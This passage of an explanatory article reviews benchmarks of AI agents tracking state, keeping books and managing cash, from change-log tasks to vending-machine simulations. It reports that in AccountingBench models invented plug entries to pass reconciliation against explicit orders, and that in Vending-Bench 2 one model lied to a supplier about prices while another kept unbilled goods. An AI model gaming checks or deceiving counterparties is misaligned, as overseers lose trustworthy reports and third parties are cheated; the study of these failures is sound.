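| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

With ordinary tool responses, GPT-5.1 reached the goal in 11 of the 50 tasks, but in only one of those without breaking a constraint. With the logs, it reached the goal in 16, seven of them without breaking a constraint. The tasks are five variants each of ten templates, so small differences between models mean little, and all four models are now about a year old. But for all four, counting only whether the agent reached its goal would have missed most of the constraint violations.

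### Missing information and failed reasoning

An agent can fail at these tasks because it lacks a fact or because it draws the wrong conclusion from the facts it has. The first kind of failure is weak evidence about an agent's reasoning, since nobody could predict the effect of a clearance rule they had never seen. Missing facts partly explain some of the scores above. Gupta and colleagues' models never got a complete list right for the first action in a sequence, and the researchers suggest this was because the models hadn't yet received any starting state. A model that has never seen a record can only guess its old value. *EnvSimBench* (2026), another test of language models as simulators, points out that no model can predict a timestamp from the system's clock without running the system.

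The change logs supply some of the missing facts, and every model did better with them. In another test, models read a finished sequence of actions and had to identify the violated constraint and the action responsible. GPT-5.1 answered 4% correctly when given tool responses and 42% when given logs. Missing information therefore caused much of the original failure.

The rest is harder to interpret. Even with the logs, agents lost track of the current state of users and incidents after many changes, and some believed they had finished a task that a workflow had already undone. No model correctly identified the tasks that were impossible to complete within the constraints, although the researchers had told the agents to report them. These look like failures of reasoning, but the agents also had to guess what their next action would trigger, because the logs show only what the workflows did,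 not the rules they follow. The logs also made the material very long. Models were accurate on sequences with one violation, which averaged 53,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and struggled on those with several, which averaged 109,000.

ScratchWorld more cleanly separates missing rules from errors in applying known ones, because the program contains all the rules. Showing models the program raised every model's score on generated projects by between 22.3 and 51.7 points, to between 41.9% and 55.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol moved from third place to first, which suggests that guessing unseen rules and following written ones are different skills. The best model still scored 44.6 points below the interpreter, and missing rules can't explain that gap. Wrong values in correctly chosen fields account for at most 6.1 points in any model, so most of the remaining errors are changes that the models missed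 or invented.

The 0.0% on real projects shows that models can't guess the rules of an unfamiliar program from one snapshot of its state. Lin and Zhang ran that test only with the program hidden, and a real project can respond to a key press in almost any way, so the result doesn't show how well models would follow those rules if they could read them.

Two other benchmarks suggest that changes are harder to follow when they involve more operations or more fields. *Grid-Bench* (2026) gives models explicit rules for changing a grid and asks for the exact final grid. The six models it tested often succeeded on single operations but got far fewer grids exactly right after longer histories. Some of the wrong grids were nearly right and included many updates that copying would have missed. In *EnvSimBench*, accuracy fell steeply once an action changed three or more fields. When five or more changed,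 many models reported no change at all, just as the copy baseline does. *EnvSimBench* also found that a model can give the agent the correct reply to an action while recording the wrong state. The agent then has no sign of the error until a later reply depends on that state.

### Correct arithmetic on the wrong number

*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including several from September 2026. Each of its 1,632 items gives a model the full history of an interaction with an environment and a final action, and the model must predict the environment's response. The environments include databases, games, scientific software and bookkeeping ledgers. The researchers ran the final action to get the true response, and a model fails an item if it gets any value wrong.

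GPT-6 Astra passed 49.57% of the items and Grok 4.6, the runner-up, 28.13%. No model passed 631 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 came third with 26.35%, but the benchmark counts refusals as failures, and it refused 675 items, mostly because of safeguards against cyberattacks. It passed 430 of the other 957, or 45%. (The items it refused may be harder or easier than the rest, so this doesn't put it level with GPT-6 Astra.)

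At least one value contradicted the true response in 53% of the failed answers. GPT-6 Astra passed 85 of 197 items about exact calculation, counting and sorting, and 37 of 82 items about usage limits.

A model can apply formulas correctly and still answer wrongly because it starts from a wrong value. In one item, the final action requires the model to determine which requests to change a resource the system should allow. The answer depends on weighted votes, and the weights are calculated from a number called the resource's capability, using formulas in the first action, 720 turns earlier. The history sets or changes this number 49 times but never prints it. GPT-6 Astra worked out the true value, 89, which gives weights of 1, 3 and 1, and correctly allowed the first request. Grok 4.6 arrived at 262, applied the formulas correctly to get weights of 4, 1 and 4, and wrongly denied the request.

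As with prediction C for the shop, a consistency check on Grok's final figures would find nothing wrong. To find the error, a tester would have to ask for the capability at intermediate points and compare the answers with a replay of the changes.

A check on resource limits would catch another error in the same benchmark. In one game, earlier turns had used up a quota for crafting items. Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that crafting another item would succeed, but the game rejected the action. The predicted reply sounds normal, so the error can be detected only by tallying the earlier turns.

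In GlobeBench, Saban and colleagues report that the models passed 43.5% of items when the action changed nothing, and only 5.1% when it also changed things that it didn't name. This gap is weak evidence that models can't predict side effects, because the researchers measured what the action changed in only 24 of the 977 items in the second group, and the models passed 51.9% of those. Nearly all the others are long audits, which the researchers assigned to the group because of how they had built them. The 5.1% pass rate shows that long audits are hard, as expected when they ask for a long answer and one wrong value fails it.

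### Trained simulators in long rollouts

GlobeBench always supplies a true history, so it can't show what happens when a model has to build on its own predictions. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained for the purpose on tens of thousands of recorded runs in text environments.

Training made single predictions much more accurate. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the trained Qwen model predicted the next observation exactly 99.9% of the time. The best model without such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples in its prompt, managed 77.0%. In SciWorld, a set of simple science tasks, the figures were 98.6% and 73.1%. The gap was smaller in WebShop, an imitation shopping site, with 79.1% for the trained model and 66.1% for the best untrained model. The untrained models had to guess the environments'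 rules from their prompts, so training helped partly by supplying those rules.

To test long rollouts, the researchers let an agent attempt a task inside the trained simulator, which predicted the response to each action. They then replayed the agent's actions in the real environment. Their consistency ratio divides the success rate of these replayed actions by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start. A ratio of 1 means that the agent succeeded as often by planning in the simulator as by working in the real environment.

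| Environment | Average consistency ratio, trained Qwen model |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.67 |

No collapse like the one Wang, Todd and colleagues had calculated for GPT-4 occurred in the first three environments. The trained models made far fewer errors per step, and many errors don't affect whether a task succeeds. Because the ratio misses those errors, it is a lenient measure. The actions can work even when some of the simulator's descriptions of the state along the way are wrong. Averages also hide some bad cases. GPT-4o-mini completed every TextWorld task inside the simulator, but only 69% of its runs succeeded on replay, so the simulated success was false in the other 31%.

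WebShop did worse mainly because its simulator has to invent search results. No amount of reasoning can reveal what a shop has in its catalogue. When Li and colleagues started the rollouts of one agent, GPT-4o, from real search results, its ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. (They also found that agents completed more purchases correctly if they tried the checkout in the simulator before committing to it.)

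The agents' behaviour also mattered, because the researchers had recorded their training runs with GPT-4o, and weaker agents took actions that such runs seldom contain. In SciWorld, GPT-4o-mini's ratio was 0.49 with a simulator trained on 4,000 GPT-4o runs. It was 0.81 with a simulator trained on the same number of runs from four different agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini.

### Changing a real database

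An agent that can look at the real state after each action may not need to predict it. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested such agents with the Thinkingbox benchmark, which has 507 tasks in retail, travel, insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated user who wants, for example, a refund or a different booking. Software then checks the database for wrong, missing and extra changes, the same errors that lower a changed-field score.

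Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts, but it succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 47.5% of the tasks. The contrast was much greater for Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, which solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time.

The model that was better at predicting responses wasn't more successful at this kind of work. GPT-6 Astra passed about twice as many GlobeBench items as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it succeeded in 58.3% of its Thinkingbox attempts, compared with 61.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks differ in many ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence that the two skills are distinct. An agent can make up for poor predictions by looking up a record after changing it, and an agent that predicts well can still fail by giving up when a tool returns an error.

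On average, 80% of failures occurred because the agent did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup. A separate category covers attempts in which the tools worked but the agent made the wrong change, such as updating the wrong record. These attempts made up 27.8% of failures by o3-pro, a model from 2025, and about 2% of failures by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. As a share of all attempts, they fell from about 22% for o3-pro to less than 1% for the two newer models. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers gave each failed attempt a single label, and an attempt with both a tool error and a wrong change may count only as a tool error.

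## Accounting checks on entries, totals and balance sheets

Bookkeeping suits consistency checks better than most work that agents do. The two sides of every entry must be equal, so software can reject an unbalanced entry without any information about the transaction. Software can also add an agent's entries to the opening balances to compute the exact closing balances, much as Scratch's interpreter computes what a program does. A tester can then compare these balances with the ones that the agent reports.

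*Is AI being asked to solve the wrong problem*, an article from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists relations that accountants need to be certain of. These include the stock and flow equation, the rule that parts must sum to the whole, agreement between the cash flow statement and the cash on the balance sheet, and the requirement that entries be complete and balanced. Software can test all of these except completeness from the books alone. If an agent never records a sale, its other entries still balance, and the books contain no sign of the omission.

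### From documents to a balance sheet

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark based on comparing reported and implied balances. Each record is a bundle of roughly eight to 35 documents from an invented business, covering a month, a quarter or a year. The model receives the text of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents, some of them irrelevant, along with the opening balances and a list of the accounts it may use. It has to return journal entries that cite their supporting documents, a final balance sheet, and a verdict on whether the documents contradict one another. People wrote the business scenarios and accounting rules, and a program combined them into records and calculated the correct answers.

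In one record, a manufacturer receives a supplier's invoice for £37,480.16. An exchange-rate notice puts the pound at $1.3234, so the manufacturer has bought $49,601.24 of raw materials and owes the same amount. By the time it pays, the pound costs $1.3720, and $51,422.78 leaves its bank account. The model has to write three entries:

- debit raw materials, credit accounts payable (money owed to suppliers): $49,601.24
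- debit accounts payable, credit cash: $49,601.24
- debit foreign exchange loss, credit cash: $1,821.54

Without the third entry the books would still balance, but they would contain $1,821.54 more cash than the bank statement.

The benchmark scores balance sheets in two ways. The first score compares the sheet the model reports with the correct sheet, and every section, such as current assets or equity, must match to the cent. For the second, software applies the model's entries to the opening balances and compares the resulting sheet with the correct one.

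Checking a model's entries and checking that its balance sheet agrees with them can give different results. In an invented example, a lamp shop starts the month with $1,000 in cash, $150 of lamps and no debts. It buys $600 of lamps on credit, sells lamps that cost $300 for $500 in cash, and pays the supplier $400. Model A writes every entry correctly but leaves the $400 payment out of the balance sheet. Model B does not record the sale, but its balance sheet agrees with its other entries.

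| Balance sheet | Cash | Lamps | Owed to supplier | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $1,100 | $450 | $200 | $1,350 |
| Model A, replayed | $1,100 | $450 | $200 | $1,350 |
| Model A, reported | $1,500 | $450 | $600 | $1,350 |
| Model B, replayed | $600 | $750 | $200 | $1,150 |
| Model B, reported | $600 | $750 | $200 | $1,150 |

Assets equal debts plus equity in every row, so checking only that identity would pass both models. Comparing Model A's two sheets exposes the forgotten payment, which leaves both cash and debts $400 too high. Model B's two sheets contain the same error, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. The tester needs the correct sheet or some record of the sale to catch it.

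### Reported and replayed balance sheets

FinBalance's main set has 710 records. In 230 of them, the documents contradict one another, and the right answer is to name the contradiction and leave the balance sheet empty. The balance-sheet scores therefore come from the other 480. The last column below compares the number of entries each model wrote, right or wrong, with the number it should have written.

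| Model | Reported sheet correct | Replayed sheet correct | Gap in points | Entries written, as a share of those expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 0 | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 4 | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 31 | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 41 | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 26 | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 29 | 94% |

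Four of the six models made Model A's mistake on a large scale. DeepSeek Chat wrote entries that implied the right balance sheet for nearly half of the records, but in most of those cases it reported a wrong one. A tester who looked only at the reported sheets would conclude that DeepSeek Chat could hardly do accounting. Gemini 3 Flash wrote better entries than GPT-5 but reported half as many correct sheets.

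GPT-5's reported and replayed sheets were correct about equally often, and it wrote most of the entries it should have. It was the only model the researchers let reason before answering, at a low setting. The other five ran with reasoning switched off, so they had to produce each total without writing out intermediate sums. The gap may therefore be a weakness of models that answer at once, rather than of language models in general. The strongest models of late 2026, none of which were tested, normally reason first.

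Grok-4.3 has a small gap because it wrote only 40% of the expected number of entries and, like Model B, often reported a balance sheet that agreed with its incomplete books. Missing entries don't guarantee agreement, though. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote only 53% of the expected number and still had a gap of 26 points.

The gap also grew with difficulty. Gemini 3 Flash reported about nine in ten balance sheets correctly on the easiest records and almost none on the hardest, while its replayed sheets went from all correct to a little under half. The hardest records combine things like foreign currency, leases and deferred tax, so the model has more entries to make and add up.

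Replaying entries is a lenient test. It compares whole sections of the balance sheet, so an entry in the wrong current asset account doesn't lower the score. It also ignores citations. On a smaller set of 143 records, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries whose accounts and amounts were right, so an auditor who followed the citations would often find an unrelated invoice. Firmer instructions about citing lowered this citation error rate by only 1.4 points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4.

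### Ledger feedback and contradictory documents

Because the models' entries were often better than their balance sheets, Tumpati and colleagues tested whether a model could repair a sheet when told where it disagreed with the entries. They ran Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the smaller set, which has 120 ordinary records and 23 contradictory ones. After each answer, software replayed the entries and sent back the difference for every section. For example, the message might say that the model had reported current assets of $48,500 but its entries implied $51,300. The model could then revise its answer once. The software computed the differences from the model's own answer, without using the correct figures.

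The share of correct reported sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in all three models. Feedback was more effective than making several attempts. The researchers compared the two on 45 records for which Gemini 3 Flash had written entries that implied the right sheet but had reported a wrong one. One round of feedback corrected 84.4% of the reported sheets, while using software to choose the best of three fresh answers corrected 28.9%.

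But the same feedback made the models worse at recognising contradictory documents. The share of contradictions they correctly identified fell by 13 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. There were only 23 such records, so these falls amount to three, four and 12 records, and Gemini's could be due to chance. A second round of feedback raised Gemini's gain in correct sheets only from 32.5 to 35.8 points, while its loss in detection grew from 13.0 to 21.7 points.

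One of the contradictory records shows how pressure to make the accounts balance can hide a problem. A business charges a customer no sales tax because of an exemption certificate, but the certificate has expired, and a tax notice in the same bundle gives California's rate as 8.25%. A model that overlooks the date will record a sale without tax, and that entry balances. If its balance sheet has an error somewhere else, the feedback will point to that error. The model can then bring every difference to zero without rechecking the certificate, which makes the final answer look more trustworthy than the first.

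Tumpati and colleagues explain the fall in detection roughly as follows: the differences push the model towards reconciling figures when it should reconsider the documents. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that overlooked the contradiction in its first answer would have failed the record without feedback too. For detection to fall, the models must have failed on records that they got right without feedback, perhaps because they withdrew a correct warning while revising.

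Without feedback, the six models named the right contradiction in 72% of their attempts on the main set's 230 contradictory records. They were best at contradictions in simple figures, and identified 98% of the cases where a bank statement's closing balance conflicted with its transactions. They identified only 23% of the cases where a business reclaimed tax that its documents didn't support. The arithmetic in those cases is correct, so a model has to know the tax rules to spot the contradiction.

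Models can also report contradictions that aren't there. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) gave models the annual accounts of 43 large American companies, some unaltered and some with one figure changed, and asked whether the numbers were consistent. In nine of 14 complete runs, the model reported errors in 95% to 100% of the unaltered accounts. In one run, the model raised no false alarms and found every altered figure, but it found only 79% of them when Panda rounded the figures realistically.

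Panda attributes the false alarms partly to missing lines and to assumptions that the prompt encouraged. Accounts often show only some of the items behind a total, so adding up the visible items gives a different number from the stated total. The prompt in these runs also listed common relations to check, and some accounting relations hold only under certain conditions. For instance, a company's net income equals the change in its retained earnings only if it hasn't paid dividends or done anything else that draws on those earnings. A model that flags every such difference will also catch all the real errors, so its detection rate has to be read alongside its false alarm rate.

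### Accuracy over several steps

In *FinMaster*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy falls as accounting tasks get longer. They simulated the transactions of five types of company and tested models from early 2025, including o3-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. These four were right almost every time when they only had to find a figure in a finished financial statement. Models like o3-mini and GPT-4.1 got 40% to 60% right when they had to calculate a simple figure from raw transactions. Accuracy dropped below 20% for calculations with several steps, and to 3% for complete financial statements.

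The number of transactions mattered as well. When it doubled from 200 to 400, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on accounting tasks fell from 21% to 15%.

In a separate set of tasks, models calculated measures of performance such as return on assets. They got 58% right when a task involved one measure and 37% when it involved several. The researchers attribute the drop to errors spreading from one calculation to the next, but a similar drop could occur even if no errors spread. If a model had an independent 58% chance of getting each measure right, and a task counted only when all were right, it would pass 34% of tasks with two measures.

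Some of the failures are easier to interpret. In one, o3-mini correctly subtracted 14,917,367.15 in payments from 20,000,000 to get 5,082,632.85, but gave 5,072,632.85 as its final answer. This is the same kind of error as a balance sheet that disagrees with its entries, and repeating the subtraction reveals the difference of exactly 10,000.

In another failure, o3-mini calculated a company's closing cash but left out the money transferred into cash from the bank. Its subtraction was correct, so repeating it wouldn't reveal the error. A check that covers both accounts would reveal it, because the transfer is deducted from the bank balance but missing from the cash balance.

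### A year of monthly closes

A company's books continue from month to month, so an agent that keeps them has to start each month with the balances it produced the month before. Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, tested this in AccountingBench, which it published in July 2025. Models worked through a year of financial records from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, and closed its books each month. To close the books, a bookkeeper records the month's transactions in the right accounts and reconciles the balances, which means checking them against outside records such as bank statements. Penrose compared the models' balances with those of certified public accountants. (The models only recorded what the company had done; they didn't make any decisions for it.)

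Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes the main results. The strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountants' after the first month, but later in the year they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

Members of Penrose's team explained how this happened in a Hacker News discussion (copied on frontpage). The first month was relatively easy because the opening balances were correct and the models could follow eight months of earlier entries. Claude and Grok 4 stayed within the accountants' range for the first few months. The published chart shows the most accurate of three runs for each model, so a typical run may have gone wrong sooner.

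The models had a fresh context each month, in which they could look up their earlier decisions, and they could write their own Python tools for arithmetic, so they weren't simply running out of memory. But errors carried over from month to month. If the opening cash figure is $10,000 too high, the closing figure will be $10,000 too high even when the agent records every transaction of the month correctly. In one case, an account's opening balance differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. In such cases, the models tended either to do nothing or to record the new transactions without removing duplicates, which made the next month's opening balances worse.

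The team also required a model to reconcile its balances with the statements before moving on, allowing only small differences for payments still in transit. Models continued to pass this check after their books had gone badly wrong, because they made the numbers agree by inventing transactions or bringing in unrelated ones of a suitable size. One agent, while having trouble with plus and minus signs, wrote in its log, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference."

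Penrose had explicitly forbidden this, which made it less common at first, but the models eventually ignored the instruction. Claude and Grok kept trying until they got past the check, while a few other models gave up. Giving up is better for the company, because a person then knows that that month's books need attention.

Any model can defeat this kind of check, because a single false entry can remove any discrepancy. If the books show $700 more cash than the bank statement, an invented $700 expense makes the two match, and the balance sheet still balances because the entry has two equal sides. Human bookkeepers do this too, and call such an entry a plug. So once an agent knows which difference must be zero, reaching zero is much weaker evidence that the books are right. A better check would also require every entry to match a document or a line on a bank statement, although FinBalance's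 results on citations suggest that someone would have to verify the match.

Other errors did not affect the balances. Claude recorded the company's web hosting bill as a software subscription instead of a direct cost of providing the company's service. Both are expenses, so cash, profit and equity are the same either way. The mistake changes only the gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, which investors in software companies watch closely.

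### Newer models

The models tested in AccountingBench and FinMaster date from 2025, and much of the evidence on newer ones comes from companies that sell accounting software or AI evaluations. Some of it is hard to use. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* (2026) ranked Grok 4.5 first among 42 models, with a score of 84.2%. DualEntry says the test has 101 questions, with 12 or 13 in each of eight categories. With so few questions, chance could easily raise or lower a score by seven points.

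Digits, another software company, compared how well general models, outsourced accountants and its own product categorized 2,000 transactions. *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports that the product has led all of Digits' benchmarks. An independent panel of accountants set the correct answers, which makes the results more credible, but Digits still chose the task. It didn't involve a balance sheet, and errors didn't carry over from one month to the next.

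Two benchmarks by companies give enough detail to interpret their results. Mercor, which produces AI evaluations, built one with Ramp, which makes finance software. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes its 160 tasks, which accountants wrote and set in ten fictional companies at the end of a month. Each task has about 14 criteria on average. Claude Fable 5 met the most, 56.4%, followed by Muse Spark 1.1 with 52.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 51.5%. Grok 4.5, which ranked first in DualEntry's test, ranked sixth of nine models in this one.

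Each model tried every task eight times, and none fully solved more than 2.6% of tasks on all eight attempts. Muse Spark 1.1 fully solved 21.5% of tasks at least once, the highest share of any model. Scores were low partly because Mercor selected tasks on which three earlier models had done badly.

The mistake behind FinBalance's gap still occurs in these models. In seven of 74 low-scoring attempts by the top three, the model reached a correct intermediate result but later dropped or contradicted it. Models more often applied the wrong rule or used the wrong source. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* argues that better document retrieval alone won't solve the problem. A harness (the software around a model) designed for accounting raised scores by an average of only 1.2 points, which fits that view.

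One of the benchmark's public examples shows how a reconciliation can miss an error that affects both sides. Costs that a law firm pays for its clients belong in an asset account for advances if the firm can recover them from the clients. The firm in the example had paid $23,500 to contract attorneys and recorded it all as an expense. Muse Spark 1.1 compared the advances account with its supporting ledger, found $0 in both, and concluded that no adjustment was necessary. The two figures agreed because neither included the $23,500. The model had found the bills but hadn't opened the document that made them recoverable.

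The other detailed benchmark uses entries from real ledgers. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026), from the vendor Entendre Finance, gave 12 models 118 crypto-asset transactions from seven organisations and asked them to reproduce the entry each organisation had made. The models included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Counting only the best of three attempts, the models got 97.8% of the amounts right on average, but they picked the right account for the central part of the entry in only 56.3% of cases.

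The models were given the value of each transaction and mostly had to copy it, so the high figure for amounts is less impressive than it looks. Choosing the account was much harder, because the typical organisation had 569 accounts and the right one could depend on who owned the other wallet or which trading strategy the payment belonged to. Some of the accounts marked wrong may also be defensible, because the benchmark accepts only the organisation's own entry, even where another accountant would have made a different one.

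The models' entries generally balanced, so a test for balance would pass most of the entries with a wrong account. Khattab and colleagues also tested their own automatic checks by replacing every amount in the correct entries with 999.99. The corrupted entries still balanced because both sides were equally wrong. They failed only the check that compared them with the correct answer, and still scored at least 85%.

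## Budgets, stock and cash over many decisions

Software can test each bookkeeping entry on its own, but it can't test a resource limit that way. Many different balances satisfy the limit, and on most days cash is far enough above zero that the limit doesn't restrict what the agent can do (economists would say it isn't "binding"). The decision that causes a violation can also come long before the violation.

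Suppose a lamp shop has $1,000 in cash and the following plan:

| Day | Event | Change in cash | Cash afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orders 30 lamps | −$450 | $550 |
| 10 | Orders 20 more lamps | −$300 | $250 |
| 20 | Banks its cash sales | +$150 | $400 |
| 30 | Rent is due | −$500 | −$100 |
| 45 | A hotel pays for lamps it received earlier | +$250 | $150 |

The shop has enough money for both orders on the days it places them. It finishes with $150, and each balance follows correctly from the one before. But it can't pay the rent on day 30 because the hotel's money arrives 15 days too late.

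The mistake is the order on day 10. The shop has $550 that morning, but even if it ordered nothing more, its cash would fall to $200 on day 30. (This assumes that the lamps it sells come from the first order.) It can therefore spend only $200, and the order costs $300. In general:

safe to spend now = lowest balance from now on if the agent buys nothing more

To calculate this, an agent has to predict every later payment and its date, which it can't do from today's balance alone.

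### Running a company's finances

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can manage cash over many decisions as the chief financial officer of a simulated lending company. The benchmark, EnterpriseArena, covers 132 months. The company starts with $15 million in cash and no debt. If its cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

Each month the model can close the books, ask for outside money, or let the month pass. A request for money may fail. If it succeeds, the company gets 70% to 100% of the amount requested after a delay of one to six months, so a model that waits to ask until cash is low may run out before the money comes.

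Before acting, the model can call tools up to 20 times. One tool returns the current cash balance. Others retrieve past records, describe the market, or project cash flow from assumptions the model supplies. But the model must close the books to get an up-to-date income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement, and this uses up its action for the month.

Two finance professionals tried the same simulation. Both survived to the end, and they closed the books in 94.3% of months. Of the 11 models' runs, Han and colleagues report that 16% survived. The averages in their results are higher, 26% for survival and 19.3% for closing the books, because they include the two professionals. Without them, the models' average rates are about 19% and 12.5%. (The remaining difference between 16% and 19% may come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose survival rate of 50% is impossible with the five runs per model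 that the paper describes.)

| | Months in which it closed the books | Runs survived |
|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 94.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.1% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 20% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 20.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.0% | 20% |

An agent that doesn't check the accounts can miss what a company owes, because the cash balance doesn't show it. On day 20 the lamp shop has $400, more than it had after its second order, but it will miss its rent in ten days. GPT-5.4 made a similar mistake over a much longer period. It checked the company's position at the start, relied on that information for the next 27 months, and took no action in 99.1% of months.

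Qwen3.5-397B was much more active but didn't do much better. It used the forecasting and market tools throughout, but it had made an optimistic plan at the start without checking the company's records, and its later forecasts reinforced that plan. It requested funding only when the cash was nearly gone.

The table doesn't show that the professionals survived because they closed the books. Mistral-Small-24B closed them twice as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro and never survived. The professionals also raised money early. Their cash passed $150 million in the first 20 months, well before economic conditions worsened for the company around months 40 to 60. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, built up the next largest reserve. A cleaner test would give some agents the closed accounts every month without their having to close the books, much as Gupta and colleagues gave agents change logs in business software,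 and see whether more of them survived. The test also needs repeating on newer models, since the ones tested date from March 2026 or earlier.

### Vending machines, simulated and real

A vending machine is a simpler business, and the cause of a failure there is easier to find. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models $500 and one simulated machine with a fee of $2 a day. The models had to email suppliers, order goods, stock the machine and set prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for a person who played once, but it sold nothing in its worst run.

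The failures usually began with a mistake about when stock would arrive. Suppliers sent an expected delivery date, and the models assumed the goods were there that morning, though they might come later in the day. When the models tried to restock too early, they got an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the models went off on tangents and rarely recovered.

Their arithmetic during these tangents was sometimes good enough to pass a consistency check. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that it had closed the business, treated the daily fee as theft and tried to report it to the FBI. It listed $24 as stolen and $476 as still at risk, which add up to the original $500. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had kept its money and demanded a refund of $272.50, $154 for 77 days of fees, and $30,500 in damages. It correctly gave the total as $30,926.50.

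Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting money. Comparing that statement with its bank balance would have exposed the error.

Backlund and Petersson also tested whether the models failed because their memory was full. Across nine models, the day sales stopped correlated only weakly (0.17) with the day memory filled up, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full.

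The Claude and Gemini models in these examples are more than two years old. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a full year, adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, and scores only the final bank balance. The best models use their tools steadily all year and are good at getting low prices. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than its predecessor.

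Agents still make mistakes with numbers. Andon Labs notes that "Models misremember prices all the time", though it doesn't report how often this costs them money. Other wrong numbers are deliberate. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for. Both tactics raise the final balance without requiring a good prediction. A tester looking for an agent's errors should therefore check its private forecasts, because the figures in its emails may be bluffs.

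*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a business in which a model runs 20 machines from one warehouse for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Deliveries take about three days, and restocking costs 35 yuan per machine visited. A program with fixed rules for reordering and pricing ended with 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000, but Claude Sonnet 5.5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged between 92,000 and 148,000.

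In one run, Kimi K3 checked that the warehouse held 4,701 units in total, but it didn't check the stock of each product before planning 49 transfers to machines. The software rejected all 49 because the warehouse didn't have enough of those products. In another run, Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse and had sold none for about a month.

GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of several machines when only three were left. It corrected the mistake, then repeated it five days later. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid for a visit to add four units to a machine that had earned 5.14 yuan since a visit the day before, which is a bad decision even if every stock figure is right. Shi and colleagues present these cases as illustrations and don't estimate how common they are.

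The newest test in this family, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, has models start businesses of their own choice with real money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra, which made no sales, came first with an average loss of $89.

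The largest loss was $503, so no business reached its cash limit. The ranking also gives little information about the models' predictions, because a model that spends almost nothing will lose little even if its forecasts are bad, and one that forecasts its costs perfectly will still lose money if nobody wants the product.

### Dividing a budget when the balance is known

In all of these businesses, a model could fail because it lacked accurate information about its resources. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a model has that information, with computation instead of money as the resource. A model receives six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning and one budget for all of them, set at 20% or 80% of what it would use without a limit. In one setting, the budget is a number of output tokens. In another, the model works as an agent with tools,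 and the budget is a number of actions. The agent can see how many actions it has left.

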